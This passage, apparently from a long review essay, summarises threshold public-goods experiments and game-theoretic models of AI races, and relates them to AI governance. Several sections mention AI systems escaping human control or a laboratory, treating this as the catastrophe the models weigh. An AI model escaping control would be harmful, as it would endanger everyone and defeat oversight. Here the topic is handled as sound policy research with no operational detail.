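The players seem to have understood the situation and responded to the incentives, so misjudgement does not explain the collapse. Some earlier experimenters had blamed similar failures on optimism, because people who are unsure how large a shared resource is tend to overestimate it. But when Barrett and Dannenberg asked their players to guess the threshold, the average guess was close to 150 in every version with an uncertain threshold. Players who disliked risk also behaved no differently from the rest.

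The theory was less accurate about how much people would give once cooperation had failed. It predicts that they will give nothing, but even in the widest range the average player gave almost eight chips. Many gave only the ten cheap ones, which cost them €1 and let them feel they had partly cooperated. In the widest range, these contributions did almost nothing to prevent the disaster.

### What people promised and what they gave

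As the range of possible thresholds widened across the five versions of the game, average pledges rose from 147 chips to 158, while the average pool of actual contributions fell by half. The higher pledges made sense in theory, because a wider range has a higher upper end, so players must contribute more chips to be completely safe.

Barrett and Dannenberg's questionnaire suggests why the pledges lost their meaning. When the threshold was known or nearly known, players mostly pledged to show what they meant to do. With more uncertainty, they increasingly pledged to get others to contribute. The others noticed, and the share who trusted their partners "very much" to keep their pledges fell from 47% in the 145–155 range to 27% in the 140–160 range and 10% in the widest. Players felt most betrayed just beyond the dividing line, where 30% felt it very much. They felt less betrayed in the widest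 range, probably because few people there had expected better.

Agreeing on an ambitious target may therefore bring a group no closer to meeting it. An observer who saw only the proposals and pledges would have thought a group facing a wide range of possible thresholds was doing better than a group that knew the threshold exactly.

### When the players do not know the odds

The students in these games knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. For most real thresholds, nobody could give them such odds. Economists call this ambiguity, a form of deep uncertainty. *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) notes that ambiguity makes it difficult to warn people who share a natural resource.

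Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of uncertainty about the threshold in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*. They used groups of six. Each player had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone lost 90% of the money they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240. For the remaining groups, a randomly chosen participant went into another room and divided 52 balls among the same values however they liked, without knowing what the balls were for. A volunteer participant drew one ball at the end of the session to set the threshold. During the game, the experimenters knew no more about the odds than the players did.

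Groups that knew the threshold contributed €121 on average, and all ten avoided the loss. Groups that knew only the odds of each possible threshold contributed €101, and groups that didn't know even those odds contributed €83. All three kinds of group proposed almost the same amount in the opening round, between €122 and €124.

The evidence that ambiguity is worse than known odds is weaker than these averages suggest. Only ten groups played under each condition, and once Dannenberg and colleagues controlled for each group's opening proposals and first payments, the remaining gap was not statistically significant. The fall from €121 to €101 is also not purely a failure to cooperate, because players in this game have less to lose the more they have already paid, which made €100 the best total for a group that knew the odds.

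The groups under ambiguity differed widely, with totals from €26 to €118. The group with the lowest total had paid in €6 in the first round, and the group with the highest had paid in €14. Across these groups, first-round payments were strongly correlated with later ones, but opening proposals were not. Dannenberg and colleagues attribute this to conditional cooperation, in which many people will contribute if they believe that others are doing so. A payment is better evidence of that than a proposal, because the player gives up money to make it. Under ambiguity, 40% of players said that they had given less than they planned because others gave little, compared with 3% when the threshold was known.

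### Early-warning signals

If uncertainty about a threshold destroys cooperation, better science might restore it. Some physical systems change their behaviour as they approach a tipping point, and researchers hope to use these changes as early warnings. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this idea in a ten-round game of the same kind, with 40 groups of six in Australia. Three-quarters of the groups began with a threshold that could lie anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132.

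The less precise warning had almost no effect. Groups that received it had a 38% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups that received no warning and 90% for groups that knew the threshold from the start. The more precise warning raised the chance to 61%, and raised contributions in the second half of the game to the level of groups that knew the threshold from the start. With only ten groups in each condition, the rise from 42% to 61% could be random variation, but the rise in contributions was statistically clear.

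Even precise information did not make most groups cautious. When the warning gave a narrow range for the threshold, a group could make itself completely safe by contributing $132, or $22 per player. Most groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which saved each player $2 but left an even chance of disaster. Only two groups in ten contributed enough to be sure of avoiding it.

Hurlstone and colleagues suggest, from their results and the 2014 experiment, that uncertainty may have to shrink to between 30% and 10% of the threshold's value before people act. Neither experiment supports a percentage that applies elsewhere. The Australian "10%" is a range of $12 on either side of $120, while the range of 145 to 155 chips, which they also call 10%, is only about 3% on either side of 150. In the derivation, the dividing line is also the loss divided by what a player saves by holding back,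 so it changes with the stakes. If the students in the 2014 game had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, even the range from 100 to 200 would have been a coordination game, because each missing chip would have added €1 to the expected loss.

A warning can also reveal that the threshold is closer than anyone thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) gave such a warning to some of 150 groups of five, recruited online in Britain. These groups at first believed that they needed between 50 and 150 tokens. After five of the ten rounds, some learned that the true figure was between 135 and 165, and others that it was between 145 and 155.

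The warned groups gave more than groups that received no warning, which made them more likely to reach the 100 tokens they had originally expected to need. But they did not give significantly more than groups that had known all along that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, and the warning may not have been enough for them to reach the new target. Part of the reason is that a group following the best joint plan for the original range would have contributed about 60 tokens by the halfway point, and its five players could add at most 100 more in the time left. That total of about 160 could not guarantee safety for a group told that it might need 165.

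This last experiment also provides the best evidence against a general collapse in contributions. Groups facing a range of 50 to 150 tokens gave about as much as groups that knew the threshold was 100. Theory predicted a total of about 66 tokens from self-interested players and about 119 from a group doing its best for all its members. The groups' contributions were consistent only with the higher figure. Uncertainty reduced contributions only when the average threshold was 150, which required people to give up three-quarters of their tokens instead of half. With 25 groups in each condition, this result is harder to dismiss than most in the field. It also has a precedent in a 2001 experiment by Suleiman and colleagues, included in Barrett and Dannenberg's survey, in which more uncertainty raised contributions when the average threshold was low.

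Uncertainty about the threshold therefore seems to do the most harm when safety is expensive. Playing over several rounds may also help, because players can see what others have paid. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that groups facing wide uncertainty had about a 42% chance of success in the repeated games and almost none in Barrett and Dannenberg's single-round game. But some of that difference comes from the rules. The threshold in the repeated games could be as low as zero, so even a small fund had some chance of being enough, while a pool of 100 chips or fewer could not be enough in the single-round game with the widest range of possible thresholds.

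### How far the games resemble AI development

Nobody knows where the danger threshold for AI lies, and this is the kind of uncertainty that undermined cooperation in the laboratory games. People may agree that a sufficiently capable system would escape human control and still not know whether that would happen with the next generation of models or ten generations later. A developer deciding whether to build the next generation is like a player deciding whether to hold back one more chip.

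The earlier example of two rivals can show this if racing now means building the next generation and the payoffs stay the same. Suppose both rivals are sure that one of the next 20 generations will bring disaster, and think each generation is equally likely to be the one. The next generation then carries a 5% risk, and each side races whatever the other does. If they knew that the threshold lay within the next five generations, the risk would be 20% and a joint pause could hold. The risk equals the break-even figure of 10% when the range is ten generations.

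If these rivals build a generation and survive, fewer possible thresholds remain, so the next step is more dangerous. They reach the dividing line after ten steps, but by then they have run a 50% chance of disaster. The example assumes that they look only one step ahead and that a disaster would be obvious at once. Rivals who planned further ahead might stop earlier. If a dangerous system could go unnoticed for years, they would learn much less from surviving and might never stop.

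The size of the loss gives some grounds for hope. In this example, if rivals thought a disaster was more than 11 times as bad as winning is good, instead of five times, they would have reason to pause before the first of the 20 generations. Losing control of a superintelligence could well be that bad. Rivals could then hold back even if the threshold might lie anywhere in a wide range, provided that both sides believed there was one somewhere in that range.

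The students knew that a threshold existed, but AI developers can't be sure that one does. This doubt lowers the expected loss from contributing too little. In the game with a range of 145 to 155 chips, a player who put the chance of a threshold at 50% would expect to lose €0.75 from each missing chip, which is too little to make her contribute it. She would contribute it only if she were at least 63% sure that the threshold was real. With a known figure of 150, 35% would be enough. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, with their median of about 0.1%, would be far below either figure.

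The concerned group did not share their doubt, so the parties also disagreed with each other, and none of these games included such a disagreement. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance*, a review of the wider literature, lists five things that influence whether groups avoid disaster, including the perceived risk of collective failure and uncertainty about the threshold, and AI developers have trouble with both of these. Persuading people that a threshold exists can still help, even if nobody can locate it. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which an uncertain threshold led to more cooperation than no threshold.

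AI also has fewer players than most of these games, but the number of players does not appear in the formula for the dividing line. Having fewer players would help if they shared a fixed total loss, because each would then lose more. If two students had shared the total loss of €150, each would have lost €75 and cooperation could have survived a range of 79 chips. In human extinction, however, every party would lose everything, however many parties there were. A small group may still find it easier to monitor one another and bargain, but none of these experiments tested that.

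A more serious difference is that one developer's breach may be enough to cause a catastrophe. In the games, chips from different players add up, so a generous player can cover for a mean one. In the groups with a known threshold, players who saw that the pledges would fall short gave more than they had promised. But if one laboratory builds a system that escapes control, the caution of the others does not make that system safer, although a leader's restraint may slow rivals who depend on copying it. An agreement among AI developers could therefore fail because a single party doubted the danger.

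Tests for dangerous capabilities are the closest thing AI has to an early-warning signal. The experiments suggest that a test which narrowed the possibilities only somewhat would change little, and a more precise test might also show that little time is left. Negotiators could instead choose a limit, as Pachocki suggests doing with perplexity, and companies have already named their own danger thresholds. An agreed number gives everyone a common target, but it doesn't recreate the game in which the threshold is known, because a developer that went slightly past the number would still add only slightly to the expected damage.

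Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of the threshold is too weak a deterrent, the parties have to create another. They point to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricts trade to enforce its limits. In their game, a fine of just over €0.20 for each chip missing from a full contribution would have made cooperation self-sustaining in the 140–160 range, and a fine of just over €0.80 would have done so in the widest range. Such a fine works wherever the threshold turns out to be. To impose one on AI developers, inspectors would have to measure how far each had fallen short, and the parties have not agreed on a unit for that.

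## Race models in which rivals do not know who is ahead

Inspectors who measured how far each developer had gone would also learn which was ahead, and if they published their findings, the developers would learn it too. The students in the threshold games had equal budgets and no race to win, so this knowledge could not affect them. AI developers differ in ability and are often unsure by how much, and some models of races between such rivals imply that they are safer if they do not find out.

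### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented a simple model that several later researchers have extended. Teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. A winner with a safety level of 0.75 causes a disaster 25% of the time and otherwise succeeds.

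A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score. If μ is below 1, that can make up for any lack of ability, but if μ is 6, it can make up for only a small part of the possible range.

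Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under three conditions. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choice. A race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5 can illustrate the three conditions.

Suppose neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's. Both choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by 1.5. A win is worth *s*, so the team gains the cut times *s*/1.5. It also loses half the size of the cut, because the half of races it would have won anyway are now riskier. The gain and the loss are equal when *s*/1.5 equals 1/2, so both teams choose a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%.

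When each team knows only its own capability, cutting safety improves a weak team's chances of winning as much as a strong team's. But the added risk matters only if the team wins, which a weak team is less likely to do. In equilibrium, each team's safety level is half its capability. Even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses a safety level of only 0.75, the level every team chooses when no team knows even its own capability. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

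If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead. Suppose it is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The laggard can overtake it by choosing a level below 0.2, and at an enmity of 1 it would rather have a small chance of success than let its rival win. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, where the laggard could not overtake it even with no precautions. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over the leads that chance might produce, the risk of disaster is 52%.

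The formulas give these risks of disaster for other races between two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in this model. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge only when enmity and μ are both low. When μ is high and capabilities are private, a reckless winner is unlikely because both teams must be weak for that to happen. Two strong teams can also be reckless if capabilities are public and the teams are close in capability.

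More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, the risk is 70% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 75% in the other two conditions.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that organisations researching AI in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. A company that tracks its own progress, as OpenAI now does, has at least some private knowledge.

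Teams would also find it hard to stay ignorant of their own capabilities on purpose. In the two-team example, each expects a payoff of 0.375 if neither knows its capability and 0.25 if both know their own, so both would gain by agreeing not to find out. But if one team secretly measured its capability while the other kept its safety level at 0.75, the first could expect about 0.41. If its rival had measured itself and set its safety level at half its capability, a team that stayed ignorant could expect at most 0.21, less than the 0.25 it would get by measuring itself too. The choice is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and a breach of the agreement would be hard to detect.

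### When luck helps decide the winner

The team with the highest score always wins in this model, but research is less predictable. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) kept most of the model for a race between two states but added luck. A state whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)). They call *m* the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably the higher score wins. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the limiting case in which *m* is infinite.

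When decisiveness is low, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances of winning, so states take precautions. The risk of disaster approaches zero as decisiveness does.

The effect of revealing capabilities depends on how close the states are. If they discover a wide gap, they compete less, because the laggard sees that cutting corners would probably not be enough to win and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. If they discover they are close, they cut their precautions sharply, because a small advantage might settle the race.

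Decisiveness determines which effect is stronger. When two states know they are level, a small cut in safety greatly raises the chance of winning if the race is decisive, but raises it much less if luck plays a larger part. These states therefore quickly become more careful as decisiveness falls. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because the eventual winner is usually some way ahead and a little more luck hardly changes its chances. Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In the paper's main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer once decisiveness exceeds 6. States that know nothing, even about themselves, are still at least as safe as states that know only their own capability.

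Making capabilities public may add little risk even in a very decisive race. With the settings of that example, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49.5% whether capabilities are private or public. But in the race with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 3, making them public doubles the risk from 15% to 30%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end, or when the technology is a new version of an existing one. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that more effort would produce a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat expectations of rapid progress as a sign that states believe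 decisiveness is high. By that standard, states' belief that decisiveness is high in AI has probably grown since the paper was written, because many people now expect advanced systems much sooner. The belief may still be wrong, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype can lead states to take unnecessary risks.

### Historical cases and an experiment

The paper illustrates the effects of information with four historical cases. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles. The US Air Force already believed it was far behind, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when the United States learned of its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a credible disclosure might have prevented this race. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, most states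 know they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not race.

The other two cases involve small gaps. The United States learned that it was narrowly behind from the public launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, and launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979, and no rival raced to match it.

These cases are weak evidence for the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and they mostly show how fast states built something or whether they built it at all, rather than how many precautions they took. The missile boast and Sputnik also came from the same government in the same month, so it is hard to separate the American responses to them.

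*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants raced in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

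Players were clearly more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They were also more likely to choose it when they were behind, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after the data had failed to support their planned hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. Unlike an AI disaster, the setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Every group could see the opponent's moves, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them would have been safer.

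### Assumptions about danger

Armstrong and colleagues' main result depends on their assumption that a winner who takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and that every team knows this. Suppose instead that such a winner causes a disaster half the time, and that precautions reduce this risk in proportion, to 0.5 × (1 − *s*). With enmity at 1 and μ at 1.5 as before, ignorance becomes the most dangerous condition instead of the safest.

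| Chance that a winner with no precautions causes a disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 49% | 26% |

Teams that know nothing about capabilities now drop all precautions, because doing so improves their chances of winning and a careless winner still succeeds half the time. When capabilities are public, the leader gives up only enough safety to keep the laggard from overtaking it. That amount depends on the size of its lead, not on the danger, so halving the danger halves the risk.

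With these settings, it is safer for teams not to know who is ahead only if a careless winner would cause a disaster more than about 79% of the time. The highest final estimate of the chance of catastrophe in the adversarial collaboration was 55%, although that figure allowed for developers taking some precautions. Teams that thought carelessness was equally likely to always cause a disaster or never cause one would behave as if the chance were 50%. Rivals who are all unsure how dangerous AI is may therefore lose the protection of not knowing who is ahead.

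When no competitor knows any competitor's capability, including its own, making the technology half as dangerous also doubles the risk of disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), found a similar effect in a different model. Making a technology safer can lead states to deploy versions they would otherwise have considered too risky, which can raise the overall risk.

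Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the losers' precautions do not affect the risk of disaster. In AI, a laboratory that is behind could still lose control of a system. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore modelled the case where the loser's safety also counts, and found that both states took fewer precautions because each bore only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. If the two states' precautions count equally and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, the safety level in the two-team example falls from 0.75 to 0.375 under their formula, and the risk of disaster rises from 25% to 62.5%.

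### When rivals can respond to each other

In both models, the rivals choose their precautions once, at the same time, and cannot make agreements. Stafford and colleagues instead let two states decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one, as in the other models. But if the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard gambles on an unsafe version because it expects to lose otherwise, so the risk falls if it catches up.

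Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider two firms that develop a dangerous technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain limit. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too, because no competitor is still advancing. If each firm learns slowly enough that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, even when immediate visibility would have prevented it.

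Better visibility can still do harm in this model if each firm suspects that the other might never stop. With faster news, a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in visibility can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, while a larger improvement restores it.

### What inspectors should reveal

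An agreement needs the visibility that Fudenberg and Koh describe, because each party has to see whether the others are complying. Secrecy also undermines restraint in their later model. Armstrong and Emery-Xu's warnings are about revealing who is ahead. Inspectors could in principle verify compliance without revealing this, by certifying that a developer is below an agreed limit and keeping its score confidential. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, so the parties would have to trust the inspectors instead.

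However, developers may not keep their own scores secret. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) includes an example in which an AI system learns whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it to a potential attacker. Revealing strength deters an attack, so an attacker who hears nothing can suspect weakness. The defender can be worse off on average than if the system had not learned its strength. Similarly, a leading laboratory might publish its results to discourage rivals, and others might infer that a silent laboratory was behind. The parties to an agreement could prevent this by promising not to publish scores, but they would have to make that promise before they knew who would benefit from breaking it.

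If the leader stops at a common limit and the others catch up, everyone will know that they are level, even if no score is public. If the agreement then collapsed, they would restart the race with no gap between them, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader takes no precautions in that situation. An agreement that held each developer at its current level would preserve the gap, but it would also reveal to the leader that it was ahead and had less need to share the gains.

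Whether a known gap makes a race safer depends on how much time a laggard could save by dropping precautions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead of 1 equals the most a team can gain by dropping all of them. If that saved a developer a year, a six-month lead, which ChinaTalk estimates American developers have, would count as 0.5, and at an enmity of 1 the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.5. If it saved three months, the same lead would count as 2, and the leader could take every precaution and still win.

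## Models of how much danger it takes to make restraint pay

Armstrong and Emery-Xu's models mostly hold the danger fixed and vary what rivals know about one another. Other researchers have varied the danger instead, to find how much would lead self-interested rivals to slow down or stop.

People who favour racing tend to assume that no realistic amount of danger would make restraint the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, model this view as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state scores 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They think these scores leave out most of the harm a race could do to its winner, including loss of control over AI and a preventive war started by a rival that fears domination. They concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they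 doubt that any real opponent is certain to. The results of the models below differ largely because of their different assumptions about the opponent.

### A pace set by safety research

In Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, up to one unit of capability a year. The safe level of capability rises by *g* units a year, where *g* is less than 1. There is no risk of disaster while both firms are at or below the safe level. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both face the same yearly risk, or hazard, of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard can either grow with the gap between that firm's capability and the safe level or stay constant whenever there is a gap.

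Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profits at a rate *a* and lowers its rival's at a rate *b*, so when both go at full speed, each firm's profits grow at *a* − *b* a year. Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two profiles. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms with equal capability advance at the rate *g* once they reach the safe level, which keeps them on it. If they are a little above the safe level, they stop until it catches up, and if they are far above it, they race. A firm that is behind its rival goes at full speed until it catches up, and the leader may wait for it.

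Suppose the firms are tied at exactly the safe level, and each earns a profit of 1 a year. They discount future profits at a rate *r*, and the hazard above the safe level is a constant *h*. Racing together is worth 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*) to each firm. Pacing together is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)), because profits grow more slowly but there is no risk. If *r* is 0.15, *a* − *b* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.5, pacing is worth 10 and racing is worth 1/(0.05 + *h*). The two are equal at a hazard of 5% a year, and at 8% racing is worth 7.7.

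This comparison shows which joint path the firms would prefer, but that alone is not enough to predict what they will do. When the hazard is below 5%, pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because either firm could do better by racing, however its rival responded. But racing is still an equilibrium when the hazard is just above 5%.

The reason is that slowing down alone costs more than slowing down together. Suppose *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1. A firm that slows from full speed to half speed gives up 10 percentage points of yearly profit growth. If its rival slows too, it gets five of them back. Slowing together therefore pays once the hazard exceeds 5%, while a leader facing a rival that never slows needs a hazard above 10%. Between those figures, both profiles are equilibria. The boundaries also depend on how fast safety improves:

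| Yearly rise in the safe level (*g*) | Only racing is an equilibrium | Both racing and pacing are | Only pacing is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Hazard below 8% | 8% to 16% | Above 16% |
| 0.5 | Below 5% | 5% to 10% | Above 10% |
| 0.8 | Below 2% | 2% to 4% | Above 4% |

Faster safety research makes restraint easier because the firms give up less growth by keeping to the safe level. If *g* were close to zero, pacing would amount to a permanent halt, and even a joint halt would be worthwhile only if the hazard were at least about 10%. Doubt about whether anyone can solve alignment therefore makes racing look more dangerous, but it also increases the growth that firms expect to give up through restraint.

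In the middle region, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can make that happen by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows until its rival draws level, finds that the rival does not intend to slow, and goes back to racing. The leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced all along. Company leaders have described a similar problem. In an earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh quote Hassabis, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

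Starting late can also make restraint less attractive than racing. If both firms are already above the safe level and the hazard is 8%, the risk continues while they wait for safety to catch up. With the numbers above, they prefer waiting to racing only if the wait is shorter than about 2.3 years. If it is longer, they keep racing, although both would have chosen to pace if they had started at the safe level.

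### How long a firm can hide its progress

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose rivals see a new model only when it is deployed, after a fixed lag. With the same numbers, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

| Yearly hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 1.0 years |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Independent evaluators working inside each company could shorten the lag by reporting the company's progress. This version of the model assumes that only deployed systems are dangerous, so it doesn't cover an AI system that escapes from a laboratory before release.

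It also uses a less demanding definition of equilibrium, under which both firms may race no matter how high the hazard is. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm's capability, so if two firms are level and one is determined to race, the other gains no safety by slowing down. The 10% upper boundary in the version without a lag comes from considering what a firm would do if it were ahead.

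### Two states that can race or pause

The two states in Roussel and colleagues' model each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, and a state that wins after pausing has none. Pausing slows a state down, but it can still win, so if both pause, one of them wins safely.

A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A disaster costs each state *C*, measured in units of a safe win. Roussel and colleagues find four "strategic worlds", depending on these values and on the gap in capability:

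- In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race.
- In Trust, the states are in a coordination game.
- In Safe Harmony, both find it rational to pause.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

For two equally capable states, the formulas put the boundaries at these values of *C*:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty about who wins (*σ*) | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
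|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

Doubling the uncertainty halves the danger needed to make a joint pause stable, because a state that races alone is less sure of winning. It also makes a unilateral pause much easier to justify. The main exception is a state so far ahead that it would almost certainly win. More uncertainty puts its lead at risk, which can make it slightly less willing to pause.

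Subversion requires a clear lead. Suppose *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1, and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner's lead is large enough for it to be careful, while the laggard gambles on its small chance of overtaking.

Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one state always wins, so *σ* measures how much luck affects which one. It is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Doubt about whether anybody can build superintelligence would shrink the prize and the danger in the same proportion, without moving the boundaries. The result therefore supports the optimistic view of uncertainty only when the rivals are unsure who will win.

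The 15% is a judgement based on the 2023 survey of AI researchers and an older survey, which put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These surveys mostly covered the risk from AI in general, rather than the additional risk from racing. With *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, a joint pause between equal states would need a *C* of at least 2.9 if the racing risk were 5%, 1.6 if it were 15% and 0.6 if it were 30%.

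The model also limits what a state loses by pausing. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18% of the time at the lower level of uncertainty. If a racing state were certain to beat a pausing one, the cost needed for a joint pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.3.

Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing as people take the danger more seriously. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows more concern, but not how governments would weigh a disaster against victory. In this model, two equal rivals would each pause without any agreement if they believed the 15% figure and considered extinction more than nine times as bad as winning is good. No major power has paused, which suggests that they doubt the danger, value victory very highly, or face pressures that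 the model omits.

A RAND model sets the advantage of moving first against the risks of uncontrolled AI, misuse and war. Its results suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration, but that cooperation can become stable if misaligned AI would do enough harm.

### How a shared disaster can drop out of the decision

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. It models two states that are each about to deploy AGI. The first to deploy incurs a cost *I* and, if the system is aligned, gains its value *V*. The other state gets a share of *V* that Tan assumes is close to zero. If the system is misaligned, both lose *D*.

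Suppose the chance of alignment is 80%, *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and the follower's share is zero. The leader expects 0.8*V* − 20 − 10, and the follower expects −20. Each state would rather lead than follow when 0.8*V* is more than 10, so when *V* is above 12.5. The expected loss of 20 from a disaster cancels out because it is the same for the leader and the follower. If *D* were 1,000, each would expect to lose 200, but the threshold would still be 12.5.

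The size of the disaster does affect whether deployment is worthwhile in itself. The leader's expected payoff is positive only when *V* is above 37.5, or above 262.5 if *D* is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the deployment threshold and this break-even point the "suicide region". If *V* is 30, for example, the leader expects to lose 6, but it deploys anyway because it would lose 20 as the follower. A larger disaster widens this region without delaying deployment.

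Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive. In Tan's version of a nuclear standoff, not attacking is worth zero instead of −20. With the same numbers, an attack would be worthwhile only if the prize exceeded 37.5, and a more destructive war would raise this threshold.

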